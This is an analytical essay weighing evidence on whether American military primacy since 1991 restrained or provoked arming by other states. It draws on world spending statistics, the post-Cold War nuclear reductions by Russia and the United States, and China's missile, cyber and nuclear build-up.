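World military spending had already fallen by 5 percent between 1988 and 1990. If American primacy caused the decline, the decline should have started around 1991 and continued while the American lead was large. An earlier International Monetary Fund study, cited by Clements and Gupta, found that the world's military burden fell by 1.3 percentage points between 1985 and 1990 and by 1.2 points over the next five years. NATO's western European members, excluding France, had cut their equipment spending by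 20 percent by the end of 1990.

Benmelech and Monteiro find that the burden had already fallen persistently from the 1950s to the late 1980s, when there were two superpowers. Real military spending rose throughout those decades, but economies grew faster. The fall in the burden after 1991 therefore partly continued an old trend.

A defender of the primacy argument could reply that the American lead was discouraging Soviet competition before the Soviet Union collapsed. On this view, Soviet leaders cut spending by a fifth between 1988 and 1990 because they had concluded that they could not keep up. If so, the cuts would matter for any later contest between a leader and a follower, but they would show the effect of losing an arms race against one rival, not of living in a world with a single great power. Budget totals also can't show whether Soviet leaders cut spending because of the American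 lead, their own economic troubles or improved relations.

The later years don't fit the argument any better. From 1998 to 2006, spending outside North America grew by 31 percent, even as North America's share of world spending rose from 44 to 48 percent. Other countries may have felt threatened, but they were also growing richer, and many had local reasons to arm.

The best evidence for restraint is that the burden never returned to its Cold War level. It was 3.6 percent in 1990, 2.5 percent in 2000, 2.2 percent in 2019 and 2.5 percent in 2025. If many states had been trying hard to overtake the United States, it should have risen. The lack of such an effort fits Wohlforth's argument that competing for first place looked hopeless. It also fits the possibility that few states wanted to compete, or that the allies rich enough to do so relied on American protection.

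### What statistical studies find

World totals show when governments spent more, but not why. To study the causes, researchers use statistics to compare many countries over many years. Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012), in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, examined how much military spending depends on the danger a country faces.

Their method has two steps, which an earlier version, *The Effects of the Security Environment on Military Expenditures*, also describes. First, they estimate the probability of a fatal military dispute between each pair of countries, and combine these estimates into the probability that a country will be in at least one such dispute in a given year. Second, they test whether countries facing a higher risk spend more, allowing for other influences such as arms races and the spending of friendly states. Estimating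 the danger in advance helps separate spending that responds to a threat from spending caused by a war already under way.

The data cover 165 countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries spend 3 percent more on their militaries for each additional percentage point in their risk of a fatal dispute. If a country's risk fell from 6 to 2 percent, its military spending would be expected to fall by roughly 12 percent.

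American primacy could therefore have reduced arming by making disputes between other countries less likely, so that those countries needed smaller forces. Nordhaus and colleagues show that it is plausible that countries arm less when disputes are less likely, but their result does not establish that American power reduced the risk of disputes. That risk could also have fallen because the Soviet-American rivalry ended. Four-fifths of the period they studied came before primacy began, so their estimate mostly describes how states behaved during the Cold War.

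Two studies by the economists Paul Dunne and Sam Perlo-Freeman compared military spending in developing countries before and after the Cold War ended, with conflicting results. *The demand for military spending in developing countries* (2003) used each country's average over a period. It found that a country's military burden depended on its neighbours' spending and on whether it was in a civil or foreign war, and that this relationship had changed little since the Cold War. The second study used the same data but followed changes within countries over time, and found evidence that the relationship had changed.

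The first result suggests that developing countries went on responding to local conditions much as before, as we would expect if American primacy made little difference to them. The second is consistent with primacy having had some effect. But comparing the years before and after 1991 can't separate the effect of primacy from that of the end of the Cold War.

A third study, *Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2008), extended the analysis to rich countries, using SIPRI data on 136 countries from 1988 to 2003. It estimated how each country's burden changed with its income, population, political system and involvement in war, and whether the burden was higher from 1988 to 1990, the last years of the Cold War.

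Estimates imply that the military burdens of NATO and Warsaw Pact countries were about 30 percent higher in 1988–90 than other factors would predict, compared with about 7 percent for countries outside the alliances. Most of the reduction after 1990 was therefore among alliance members. If American primacy had discouraged arming everywhere, the difference between the two groups should have been smaller.

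Dunne and colleagues also measured how countries respond to each other's military spending, in a sample that left out most members of the two alliances. For each country, they defined a "security web" of the neighbours and regional powers that affect its security. When spending in the web rose by 10 percent, the country's own military burden rose by about 1.2 percent. Spending by hostile countries within the web had no clear additional effect. Dunne and colleagues suggest that governments may be copying their neighbours' equipment or responding to shared dangers, such as a nearby war, rather than racing against a particular enemy.

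Countries vary widely around this average. Dunne and colleagues estimated separately how each of 35 countries responded to its rivals' spending. Eight clearly spent more when their rivals did, five clearly spent less, and the other 22 showed no clear response. Dunne and colleagues caution that each estimate rests on few years of data. Even so, the spread makes it doubtful that one number could describe how followers respond to a rival.

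Another reason the study is a poor test of American dominance is that Dunne and colleagues usually left superpowers out of a country's security web. They reasoned that no conventional military budget could defend against a superpower. Wohlforth gives a similar reason for expecting states not to compete with the United States. Because Dunne and colleagues assumed that countries ignore superpower budgets, their study can't show whether they do.

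One result does seem to bear directly on primacy. Being an enemy of the United States or the Soviet Union was associated with a military burden about half as large as a country would otherwise have had. This may mean that a superpower's hostility discourages countries from arming, but the estimate depends on only four countries whose status changed during the period: Angola, Cambodia, Turkey and Serbia. Turkey's enemy was the Soviet Union, not the United States. Dunne and colleagues suspect that the result is an anomaly.

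### Spending in 2025

The United States accounted for 33 percent of world military spending in 2025, down from 37 percent in 2024. Its spending fell by 7.5 percent to $954 billion, mainly because Washington approved no new military financing for Ukraine. SIPRI counts such aid as spending by the donor, so the drop is not good evidence that America spent less on its own forces. The United States spent 2.8 times as much as China, compared with 3.2 times the year before. Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026, according to SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026).

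Spending outside the United States grew by 9.2 percent in real terms. It rose by 14 percent in Europe and by 8.1 percent in Asia and Oceania, the fastest increase there since 2009. SIPRI's researchers point to wars, regional tensions, American pressure on allies, and growing doubts about American support.

The American share falls automatically whenever other countries spend more, so it can't be treated as an independent cause of their spending, even though the figures appear to match the prediction that restraint weakens as the American lead shrinks. If the United States had kept its budget unchanged in 2025, growth elsewhere would still have reduced its share by about two percentage points. Europe contributed the most to that growth. Russia and Ukraine were in their fourth year of full-scale war and NATO members were rearming, so these countries had strong reasons to spend more even if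 the American lead had stayed the same.

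## The Russian and American nuclear arsenals after the Soviet collapse

Russia is the best candidate for a rival that American dominance discouraged from arms racing. By the late 1970s the Soviet Union had more nuclear warheads than the United States, and after 1991 Russia got rid of most of them. But the two superpowers had agreed on many of the cuts before the Soviet Union dissolved, and Russia made others because it could not afford to replace old missiles. When its finances recovered, it began to modernise its arsenal, even though the United States was still far ahead in most other kinds of military power.

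### How far the arsenals fell

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell 83 percent from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date. Russia has 5,420 of these warheads and the United States has 5,042. Excluding retired warheads awaiting dismantling, Russia has about 4,400 and the United States about 3,700.

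*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, gives the same world total, but the same researchers work on both counts, so the match is not independent confirmation. The Russian figure is less certain than the American one. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's usable warheads at about 4,600.

Most of the reduction happened in the 1990s. Declassified American government figures show that the country's stockpile halved from 22,217 warheads in 1989 to 10,979 in 1994. The largest drop, of 5,300 warheads, came in the year to September 1992. The stockpile then hardly changed until 2002, the period when American primacy was least in dispute.

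The American stockpile halved again between 2003 and 2009. No treaty required the cut, and George W. Bush ordered most of it when no other state came close to American strength. It is the best evidence in the nuclear record that a secure lead can make the leading state willing to arm less.

### Agreements made before primacy

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In July 1991, after nine years of negotiations, Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush signed START I, which allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union dissolved five months later. Russia finished making the START I cuts in 2001, but the two superpowers had agreed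 to these equal limits before the Soviet collapse.

American technology may have pushed Gorbachev towards these agreements. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, he refused deep cuts unless Reagan confined his planned missile defences to the laboratory. He dropped that condition for intermediate-range missiles a few months later, after Soviet scientists advised that cheap countermeasures could defeat such a system. Fear of American missile defences was therefore probably not decisive. The cost of the arms race to a weak Soviet economy is a more plausible reason for the agreements.

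The fastest cuts were made without a treaty. In September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev made similar pledges eight days later. Bush worried that a disintegrating Soviet state would lose control of its warheads, and he hoped that American cuts would give Moscow a reason to lock up or destroy its own. He made the largest one-year reduction in the American stockpile because he feared Soviet weakness, rather than because he was confident in the American lead.

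### American money and Russian poverty

In November 1991 Congress set aside $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, under a programme named after the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Over the next two decades the programme paid to destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles and more than 30 missile submarines, and helped move warheads out of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Under a separate 1993 agreement, the United States bought 500 tonnes of uranium from Russian weapons, enough for roughly 20,000 warheads, and used it as reactor fuel.

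None of this was discouragement. The leader paid the follower to disarm, and the follower needed the money.

Russia could not have kept its Soviet arsenal in any case, because its missiles and submarines were wearing out and it was replacing very few of them. The physicist Pavel Podvig noted in *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006) that Russia deployed only 42 of its new Topol-M missiles between 1997 and early 2006. He expected its land-based missiles, which numbered 1,398 in 1990, to fall to as few as 150 by about 2010.

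Russia's diplomacy in these years suggests that it had not stopped competing. In 2000 it proposed a ceiling of 1,500 long-range warheads for each side, while the United States wanted a higher one. A low ceiling would have let Russia remain equal to the United States at a price it could afford. Russia had no hope of matching American conventional forces, but it used treaties to limit the American nuclear arsenal to the size of its own.

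### The end of the missile defence treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each superpower only a token defence against long-range missiles. If neither side could block a retaliatory strike, neither could gain by attacking first, and neither needed to build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty, arguing that the country needed protection against states such as North Korea and Iran. The United States withdrew in June 2002.

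Vladimir Putin called the American decision to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002 he and Bush signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads by the end of 2012. In *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), James Wirtz estimated that the two countries would by then have cut their deployed long-range warheads by about 80 percent from the level of the late 1980s. The American withdrawal therefore did not stop the reductions.

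The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty also ended START II, a 1993 agreement between the two countries that would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Russia's parliament had made its approval of START II depend on the ABM Treaty, and Russia abandoned the agreement the day after the withdrawal took effect. But Russia also had a financial reason to do so, since loading several warheads on each missile is the cheapest way to keep up with a richer rival.

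By 2017 the American system had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop a full Russian attack. Russian planners worried instead that the United States might first destroy most of Russia's missiles on the ground, then use its interceptors against the few that Russia could still launch.

### The 2006 first-strike calculation

In *The End of MAD?*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2006) concluded from their calculations that the United States was close to being able to destroy all of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, an ability they called nuclear primacy. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side could still devastate the other after suffering a first strike.

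Lieber and Press modeled an attack of 2,890 American warheads on 799 Russian targets, more than three per target on average. They assumed that Russia was at its normal peacetime readiness, with its submarines in port, its bombers on a few runways and its mobile missiles in their garrisons. They also assumed that Russia's decayed warning system would not give its leaders time to launch before the first warheads landed. Under these conditions the attack could destroy the entire Russian force, and the United States would still have more than 350 deployed warheads. Lieber and Press also varied the accuracy and reliability of the American weapons to see how much the result depended on them.

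They attributed the change to the decay of Russian forces and the greater accuracy of American ones. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (Lieber and Press, 2016) adds that the United States had kept, and in some cases improved, the weapons best suited to a first strike while cutting its total number of warheads. An arsenal can therefore become more threatening as it gets smaller, especially when the other side's arsenal is also shrinking and leaves fewer targets to hit.

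Podvig objected that the reported decay was partly an illusion. Lieber and Press had noted that Russia had 58 percent fewer intercontinental missiles than the Soviet Union in its last days. But both countries were reducing their Cold War arsenals, and since 1990 American land-based missiles had fallen by 50 percent, bombers by two-thirds and missile submarines by 58 percent. Podvig also doubted that Russia's mobile missiles would all be in their garrisons, since some evidence suggested that up to a quarter could be in the field in peacetime. Lieber and Press replied that, according to experts they had interviewed, at times none were in the field. The disagreement matters because a few surviving missiles could destroy several American cities.

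Wirtz objected on political grounds that an American president has no reason to attack in calm times, when Russian forces are vulnerable. In a crisis a president might be tempted, but by then Russia would have sent its submarines to sea and dispersed its missiles. Lieber and Press answered that great powers do not usually leave their forces open to surprise attack, least of all Russia, which Germany had invaded without warning in 1941. They added that Russian crews who rarely patrolled were losing the skills they would need to hide.

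The Pentagon also disputed the analysis. In *Nuclear Exchange* (Flory, Payne and colleagues, 2006), Peter Flory, an assistant secretary of defence, complained of numerous errors. Podvig, though a critic himself, thought Lieber and Press handled Flory's reply well. Flory denied that the United States deliberately designed its weapons to destroy other countries' nuclear forces, but Podvig observed in *Nuclear primacy again* (2006) that a capability can exist without the intention. A rival that must plan years ahead will give more weight to the capability than to the intention.

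The calculation is best read as a worst case. It shows that a successful first strike had become conceivable under favourable assumptions, which was not true in the later Cold War, but it does not establish that an American president could have counted on success.

### Two predictions about Russia's response

The exchange also produced a rare forecast that later events can test. The political scientist Tom Sauer predicted that neither Russia nor China would take significant countermeasures. He thought that neither felt directly threatened, that both knew the taboo against using nuclear weapons was strong, and that a single weapon certain to survive an attack would be enough to deter one. Lieber and Press, by contrast, thought American improvements would push both countries to enlarge and modernise their arsenals and keep them at higher readiness.

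One surviving weapon would probably not be enough to deter a nuclear attack. In the 1950s, American war plans called for an all-out nuclear attack if a Soviet invasion of Europe seemed imminent, even though American leaders were never certain of escaping retaliation. Washington changed those plans only when it concluded that enough Soviet weapons would survive to destroy several American cities.

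Early Russian reactions were mixed. According to Lieber and Press, Putin promised higher defence spending to check American nuclear primacy, and other officials called for faster missile production. Safranchuk (2006), a Russian nuclear analyst, found that even conservatives such as the retired general Leonid Ivashov dismissed the idea that the United States had achieved primacy. Russia later modernised its arsenal, which fits Lieber and Press's account better than Safranchuk's, but did not enlarge it. The 2010 New START treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In its last full declaration under the treaty, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, by the treaty's counting rules, on 540 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*.

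### The weapons announced in 2018

On 1 March 2018 Putin presented new nuclear delivery systems, each designed to evade missile defences, and described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Sarmat, a very large intercontinental missile, can carry many warheads and approach the United States over the South Pole, away from the main American radars. Avangard is a glider that separates from its rocket and manoeuvres at more than five times the speed of sound, which makes its path hard to predict. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile that can fly low for very long distances. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo, which missile interceptors cannot stop.

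These designs support the view that American superiority provoked Russia. A country that only wanted to replace old missiles would not have needed a nuclear-powered torpedo. Russian leaders had also complained about missile defence for years before 2018, so Putin did not invent the grievance for the speech.

There is also good evidence that Russia would have modernised anyway. Topol-M entered service in 1997, and Russia began building its first Borei-class missile submarine in 1996, years before the United States left the ABM Treaty. Sarmat replaces an ageing Soviet missile built in Ukraine, and after 2014 Russia could no longer rely on Ukrainian help to maintain it. Soviet engineers started work on Avangard's predecessor in the 1980s in response to Reagan's missile defence plans. Those plans were also a provocation, but they came when the United States and the Soviet Union were equal superpowers,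 before American primacy.

The most plausible account combines the two explanations. The age of Russia's existing weapons and the money available explain why it bought new missiles and submarines, and most of the timing. American missile defence explains why it also paid for unusual weapons such as Burevestnik and Poseidon. Weapons laboratories may have used the American threat to win funding for projects they already wanted, which would make the two explanations hard to separate even with full access to Russian records.

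Russia's progress since 2018 also suggests resources are the tighter limit. Kristensen and Korda report Sarmat is more than eight years late and has failed most of its flight tests. They blame sanctions, poor industrial performance and the demands of the war in Ukraine. Russia says it has equipped two missile regiments with Avangard. It also says Burevestnik flew 14,000 kilometres in a test in October 2025, but the missile is probably several years from deployment. Russia launched the submarine meant to carry Poseidon in November 2025.

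This is an arms race only if the United States is arming in response. Its largest projects, a new intercontinental missile, submarine and bomber, replace old equipment and would probably exist without the Russian programmes. But when the Pentagon proposed a nuclear cruise missile for submarines in 2018, it cited Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and its violation of the INF Treaty. The United States left the treaty in 2019. Kristensen and Korda point out that the planned missile breaks an American pledge of 1992 and could lead to the first significant increase in the American stockpile since 1996.

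### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals. Putin had suspended Russia's participation in 2023, though both countries said they would respect the limits. He later offered to keep to them after the treaty ended. Donald Trump declined, and his administration called for a new agreement that would include China, as the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) recounts. According to a source quoted in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), by August Moscow and Washington were not discussing the subject, and Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

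Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, as The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China, which is expanding its arsenal, still rejects three-way reductions because it has far fewer warheads than Russia or the United States.

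Either country could now deploy more warheads without building any. According to The Washington Times (2026), the United States could load more of them onto existing missiles and reactivate empty launchers, while Russia would mostly rely on modernised missiles that carry more warheads each. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States has 1,930 warheads in reserve, compared with 810 long-range warheads in Russia's reserve. The larger American reserve gives Russia a practical reason to want the old limits back.

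Neither Russia nor the United States has clearly begun to increase the number of its nuclear weapons. The number of usable warheads worldwide rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), but the American stockpile was nearly stable. Kristensen and Korda raised their estimate for Russia partly because of new information about existing forces. In March 2026, the State Department saw no sign of a large increase in Russia's short-range nuclear weapons.

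Missile defence could change this. Trump's Golden Dome programme, which he ordered in January 2025, is meant to stop attacks by major powers as well as by states like North Korea, and includes interceptors in orbit. Trump put the cost at $175 billion, but the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion to $3.6 trillion, according to Kornev and Leonova's *Золотые купола* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia. Lamb and Grego (2026) argue against the project in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. Even if they are right, Russia has to decide what to build years before it can know how well the system works. With no treaty in force, adding warheads to existing missiles would be one of its quickest responses.

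## China's military build-up under American superiority

China is the most important test of whether American superiority provoked rivals, because no other country at odds with the United States developed an economy large enough to support a challenge. China built some weapons specifically to fight American forces, and Chinese sources link some of these to particular American actions. But for most of the period it did not try to match the United States ship for ship or plane for plane, and the reasons for many of its weapons were older or more local.

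In the 1980s China cut its forces as its leaders put economic growth first and repaired relations with both superpowers. In the 2016 Oxford University Press volume edited by Mahnken and colleagues, Tai Ming Cheung calls this a period of routine modernisation. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, replaced some obsolete equipment but could do little beyond the country's land borders. In June 1989 the PLA crushed the protests in Beijing. The Communist Party was indebted to the army, and large budget increases followed. This reason for higher spending arose before the Soviet collapse and was unrelated to American power.

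### The Gulf War of 1991

In early 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait with unexpected ease. Chinese commanders took notice because Iraq had fought much as they planned to fight. The F-117, an American aircraft that radar could hardly detect, flew 2 percent of the attack missions and hit nearly 40 percent of the strategic targets, such as command centres. It typically took 38 ordinary aircraft for eight to bomb three targets, whereas 20 F-117s could attack 37 targets.

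The Gulf War affected China mainly by changing its military doctrine. In 1993 the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA, issued new strategic guidelines that emphasised precise, well-timed attacks on an enemy's weak points. The PLA began preparing for local wars fought with advanced technology. There is good evidence that the war influenced the guidelines. Chinese military writers studied it closely, and Cheung and Mahnken both link the guidelines to the war and the end of the Cold War.

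The link between American superiority and particular weapons is much weaker. Short-range ballistic missiles with conventional warheads became the core of the later build-up, but China had begun developing its two main types, the DF-15 and DF-11, in 1985. It wanted the missiles because it feared a Soviet attack from the north and lacked aircraft that could strike far behind the front. It also hoped to sell them, and Syria agreed to buy the DF-15 in 1988. That same year, the PLA decided to station conventional missiles opposite Taiwan, three years before American primacy began.

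American pressure then unintentionally helped the programme. Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist who has studied hundreds of Chinese sources and interviewed more than 50 Chinese experts, explained how in a talk at UCLA. The United States pressed China to cancel missile exports to the Middle East. The PLA's missile branch, which at the time operated only nuclear weapons, worried that it would have no part in a local war, so it seized the chance to take on conventional missiles. American pressure kept these weapons out of the Middle East but helped create a missile force that now threatens American bases.

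### The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96

Taiwan governs itself, but Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. In 1995 the United States granted a visa to Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, and China protested by test-firing missiles into the sea near the island. In March 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. Chinese leaders had previously been unsure whether the United States would help Taiwan in a war. Cunningham argues that the crisis convinced them they had to prepare for a limited war against a nuclear-armed opponent with much stronger conventional forces.

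In December 1995 China decided to build a larger, more accurate and longer-range force of conventional missiles, able to hit both Taiwan and American forces in the region. Mahnken reports that its short-range arsenal grew from 30–50 inaccurate missiles in the mid-1990s to 1,000–1,200 accurate ones by 2010. The timing supports a link to the crisis, but China made the decision three months before the two carrier groups gathered. Chinese commanders were reacting to the visa and to their own missile tests, which they thought had warned off both Taiwan and the United States.

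The DF-21D, a ballistic missile designed to hit ships up to 1,500 kilometres away, is more likely to have been a response to the carriers. A Chinese state aerospace company began studying its feasibility in 1996. The immediate aim was to keep American carriers at least 2,000 kilometres from the coast, so that their strike aircraft and cruise missiles could not reach it.

Even the DF-21D, which American superiority gave China a reason to want, has mixed origins. It descends from a submarine missile that China developed against the Soviet Union. Chinese leaders doubted that their submarines could get close enough to fire it, so in the early 1970s they ordered a land-based version. Chinese engineers later studied the guidance of an American missile, the Pershing II, and published more than fifty articles about its technology. Imitating it helped them build the DF-21D.

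The dispute over Taiwan would have led China to arm even without American involvement. Lee and his successor, Chen Shui-bian, sought international recognition for the island as a separate state, and Beijing wanted to be able to stop them by force. American superiority better explains the weapons that China would need only against a stronger navy, including submarines and anti-ship missiles. China modernized its submarine fleet without enlarging it. According to US naval intelligence figures that Cheung cites, the modern share of the fleet rose from 7 percent in 2000 to more than 40 percent in 2010, while the total fell from 66 boats to 63.

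### The embassy bombing of 1999

In May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The United States said it was a mistake, but many Chinese leaders still believe it was deliberate.

This case offers the strongest evidence that an American action changed Chinese weapons policy. According to a biography of General Zhang Wannian, then a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, the commission held an emergency meeting and decided to speed up work on "Assassin's Mace" weapons, which exploit a stronger opponent's vulnerabilities. China's leader, Jiang Zemin, wanted the PLA to develop whatever the enemy feared most. Cheung thinks the decision grew into a large programme called the 995 Project, which China has never officially acknowledged.

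Jiang did not say which weapons he wanted. Cunningham recounts in *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham* that Zhang passed on the order and the chief of the general staff stressed that the PLA needed ways to beat a stronger enemy. Small groups of officers studied the Kosovo war and sent recommendations to Jiang. China then began developing cyber weapons that could disrupt an enemy's computer networks. Jiang approved anti-satellite weapons a few years later, and in January 2007 the PLA destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile.

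The biography is not a neutral source, because the army's own press published it in 2011 and the army benefits if its weapons look like a necessary response to a foreign threat. Cunningham's case is stronger because she compares several kinds of source and tests another explanation, that China acquired these weapons once the technology became available. She finds that China had the technical basis to pursue them before the crises but decided to do so only afterwards.

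### A substitute for matching American forces

To explain these choices, Cunningham starts with a problem that every nuclear-armed state faces, which is how to put military pressure on another nuclear power without starting a nuclear war. The United States has relied on conventional forces strong enough to win outright. Pakistan and Russia have threatened to use nuclear weapons first.

China's conventional forces were far behind America's, and catching up could take decades. Its leaders also doubted that anyone would believe a threat to start a nuclear war with a country that could retaliate. They wanted a credible way to pressure Washington that they could acquire quickly. Cunningham (2022), in *Strategic Substitution*, argues that China found one in "information-age weapons", her term for precision conventional missiles, offensive cyber operations and anti-satellite weapons.

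These weapons could do serious damage over long distances, and China could develop them much faster than a navy equal to America's. Threats to use them were more believable than nuclear threats because the weapons were far less destructive. They also made nuclear war more likely without China having to threaten it explicitly, since an attack on satellites or computer networks could disrupt systems that American nuclear forces depend on. To respond with nuclear weapons, Washington would have to use them first.

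The American lead therefore discouraged China from a quick attempt to match American conventional forces, but pushed it into another kind of competition. Chinese leaders ruled out the attempt for much the same reason Wohlforth gave in 1999, that it was hopeless for the foreseeable future, but they did not conclude that all resistance was hopeless.

No serious crisis has tested whether the approach works, and some of its advantages have faded. By about 2010 China itself depended heavily on computer networks, and its leaders tightened control over the PLA's cyber units because they worried that an unauthorised cyberattack could bring retaliation they had not planned for. The United States has begun replacing a few very expensive military satellites with large groups of cheaper ones, which would make an attack on any one of them less damaging.

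### Three phases of competition

Mahnken divides the development of armaments since the Cold War into three phases. In the first, only the United States could use precision weapons on a large scale, and no enemy could stop it from moving its forces across the oceans. American officers expected this to last. In a survey of 1,900 officers in 2000, only 9 percent thought future enemies would be able to destroy ports, airfields and similar sites with long-range precision weapons, and 12 percent thought enemies could use such weapons against carrier groups at sea.

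In the second phase, precision weapons spread and other states developed counter-measures. Satellite navigation and commercial satellite images had made accurate weapons much cheaper. China went furthest, building missiles, submarines, sensors and other "anti-access" systems meant to keep an enemy's forces out of a region. In surveys in 2002 and 2006, 69 percent of American officers expected that enemies would be able to stop them from using ports and airfields within a decade.

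In the third phase, the United States responded. In a 2006 review, the Pentagon warned that Chinese modernisation was upsetting the military balance in Asia. In its next review, in 2010, it told the Navy and Air Force to develop a joint plan, known as Air–Sea Battle, for defeating anti-access weapons. The two services opened an office for the plan in August 2011.

Mahnken calls this a competition but not an arms race. In a classic race, each side watches the other closely and answers its moves fairly quickly. But about fifteen years passed between China's decision to expand its missile force and the order for Air–Sea Battle, and the United States spent much of that time fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. Habit and bureaucratic interest also influenced China's choices. The missile branch preferred ballistic missiles, and the aerospace industry favoured small improvements to existing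 designs. Mahnken doubts that either country was the main reason for the other's modernisation.

Cheung sees more racing, though he distinguishes a race from a "chase", in which one state arms intensively to catch up with a rival so far ahead that it doesn't need to respond. He thinks China was in a local race with Taiwan from the early 1990s, and finds that it moved towards a regional race with the United States, Japan and India from the late 2000s. China and the United States responded to each other most directly in anti-access and cyber weapons, and perhaps in space. But in 2016 he still described the overall pattern as a mixture of modernisation and racing.

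Cheung writes of racing, but he also gives weight to domestic pressure. Ten large state companies dominate China's defence industry, and they lobby for expensive projects. The head of one shipbuilder publicly called for China to build its own aircraft carriers soon after his company finished refitting the country's first, a secondhand ship. Carriers are a poor way to counter a stronger American fleet, so prestige, commercial interest and disputes with weaker neighbours probably explain them better than American provocation does.

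The two scholars disagree mainly about how closely two build-ups must be connected to count as a race. If a race requires each side to arm in response to the other, there was no Chinese-American race before about 2010, because only China was responding. Later events support Cheung's view. In a UCLA talk, Cunningham lists the creation of the US Space Force and the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty among the steps that reduce the pressure China can exert with its new weapons. The treaty had kept the United States from deploying a class of missiles in which China had become the world leader, although the United States also left because of Russian violations.

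The American lead may have held back a race by making the United States slow to react. Officers who did not believe an enemy could hit their bases had little reason to ask for defences or new weapons. This differs from discouraging a rival, because China was still arming. It also meant that China could make considerable progress before the United States responded.

### Spending that grew with the economy

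China's military spending has risen for 31 consecutive years, the longest run of any country in SIPRI's database. It reached an estimated $336 billion in 2025, up 7.4 percent from 2024 and 62 percent from 2016, after adjusting for inflation. Taken alone, these figures look like strong evidence of an arms race.

The main evidence against that reading is China's military burden, the share of GDP it spends on its military. That share averaged 1.7 percent from 2016 to 2024 and was the same in 2025. The United States spent 3.1 percent in 2025. At that rate, China's budget would have been more than $600 billion. Fearon's model predicts that the smaller of two rivals will usually carry the higher burden, but China's was little more than half of America's.

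Official secrecy makes the Chinese figure uncertain. The Long Term Strategy Group, a consultancy, estimates that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026). The $158 billion is about half of SIPRI's estimate of China's total military spending. China may devote a far larger share of its military budget to equipment than the United States does, or SIPRI's total may be too low. But even if China spent 50 percent more than SIPRI estimates, its military burden would be about 2.6 percent of GDP, still below the American level.

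China's military spending has remained a steady share of its economy, which shows that China has not strained its economy to overtake the United States. It could still be reacting to American forces, because economic growth has paid for larger military budgets every year. Japan and Taiwan have also increased their budgets. China's choice of weapons is therefore better evidence of a reaction than the size of its budget, and it suggests that American forces are one of China's main targets.

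### The nuclear expansion

Until recently, China's small nuclear arsenal seemed to contradict the idea that American superiority provokes rivals. According to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), China had about 290 warheads in 2019, mostly on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the arsenal at about 620. Since 2020 China has built roughly 350 new silos for long-range missiles, 320 of them in three desert fields.

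Some of this force is not yet ready. Kristensen and colleagues reach a total of 620 warheads only by assuming that China has produced as many as 160 for missiles in the new silos. The Pentagon says that China has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 silos, but commercial satellite images have not shown loading on that scale. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from the missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had no more than about 34 deployed as of January 2026.

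The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the arsenal grew by about 20 warheads in 2025. It would have to grow by roughly 75 to 95 a year to reach 1,000 by 2030. The Pentagon noted in its 2025 report that production had slowed.

American forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal have erred in both directions. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, but even in 2020 the Pentagon counted only a little over 200. More recent forecasts have been too low. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as saying in 2025 that China had outpaced every earlier estimate.

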